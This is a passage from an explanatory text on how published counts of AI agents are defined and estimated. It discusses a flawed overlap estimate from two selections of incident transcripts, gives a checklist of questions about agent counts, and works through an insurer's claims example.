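The insurer can avoid this by first defining which sessions to count. It could estimate how many sessions started between noon and one o'clock, using two records that each cover the whole hour. The estimate would include sessions that have since ended and exclude any that started later.

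The formula gives a meaningless result for the two selections of transcripts from the OpenAI incident. They contained about 285 and 1,196 transcripts, and about 1,300 together, so they shared about 180. From these figures, the formula gives roughly 1,900 agents. But the selections were not two attempts to list the same group. The first search also picked up transcripts for signs of intrusion unrelated to the board. The searches were not independent either, since both used the board's location as a search term. Tracing a random sample of messages was a much better check.

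### Questions to ask

1. What is one agent: a model, an account, a run or something else? Are subagents included?
2. What did an agent have to do to be counted?
3. Does the number refer to one moment, an average or a total, and over which dates?
4. Who issued the identities, and what does it cost to create another?
5. How did the publisher find duplicates and agents with more than one name?
6. Which records could be missing, and did anyone check the count against a separate source?
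7. Did someone count every case, or did they estimate or use a classifier? How often is it wrong?
8. If the number is part of a rate, do the numerator and denominator cover the same agents and dates?
9. Does the publisher gain from a high or a low number?

Suppose a rival insurer announces that it has "5,000 AI agents at work on claims" and, like the insurer, it uses a half-hour main instance and two subagents for each claim. If 5,000 is the number of runs in a day, the rival handles about 1,670 claims a day, less than half of the insurer's 3,840. If it is the average number of main instances running at once, the rival handles 240,000 claims a day, more than sixty times as many as the insurer. The answers to the first and third questions are enough to show which case applies.
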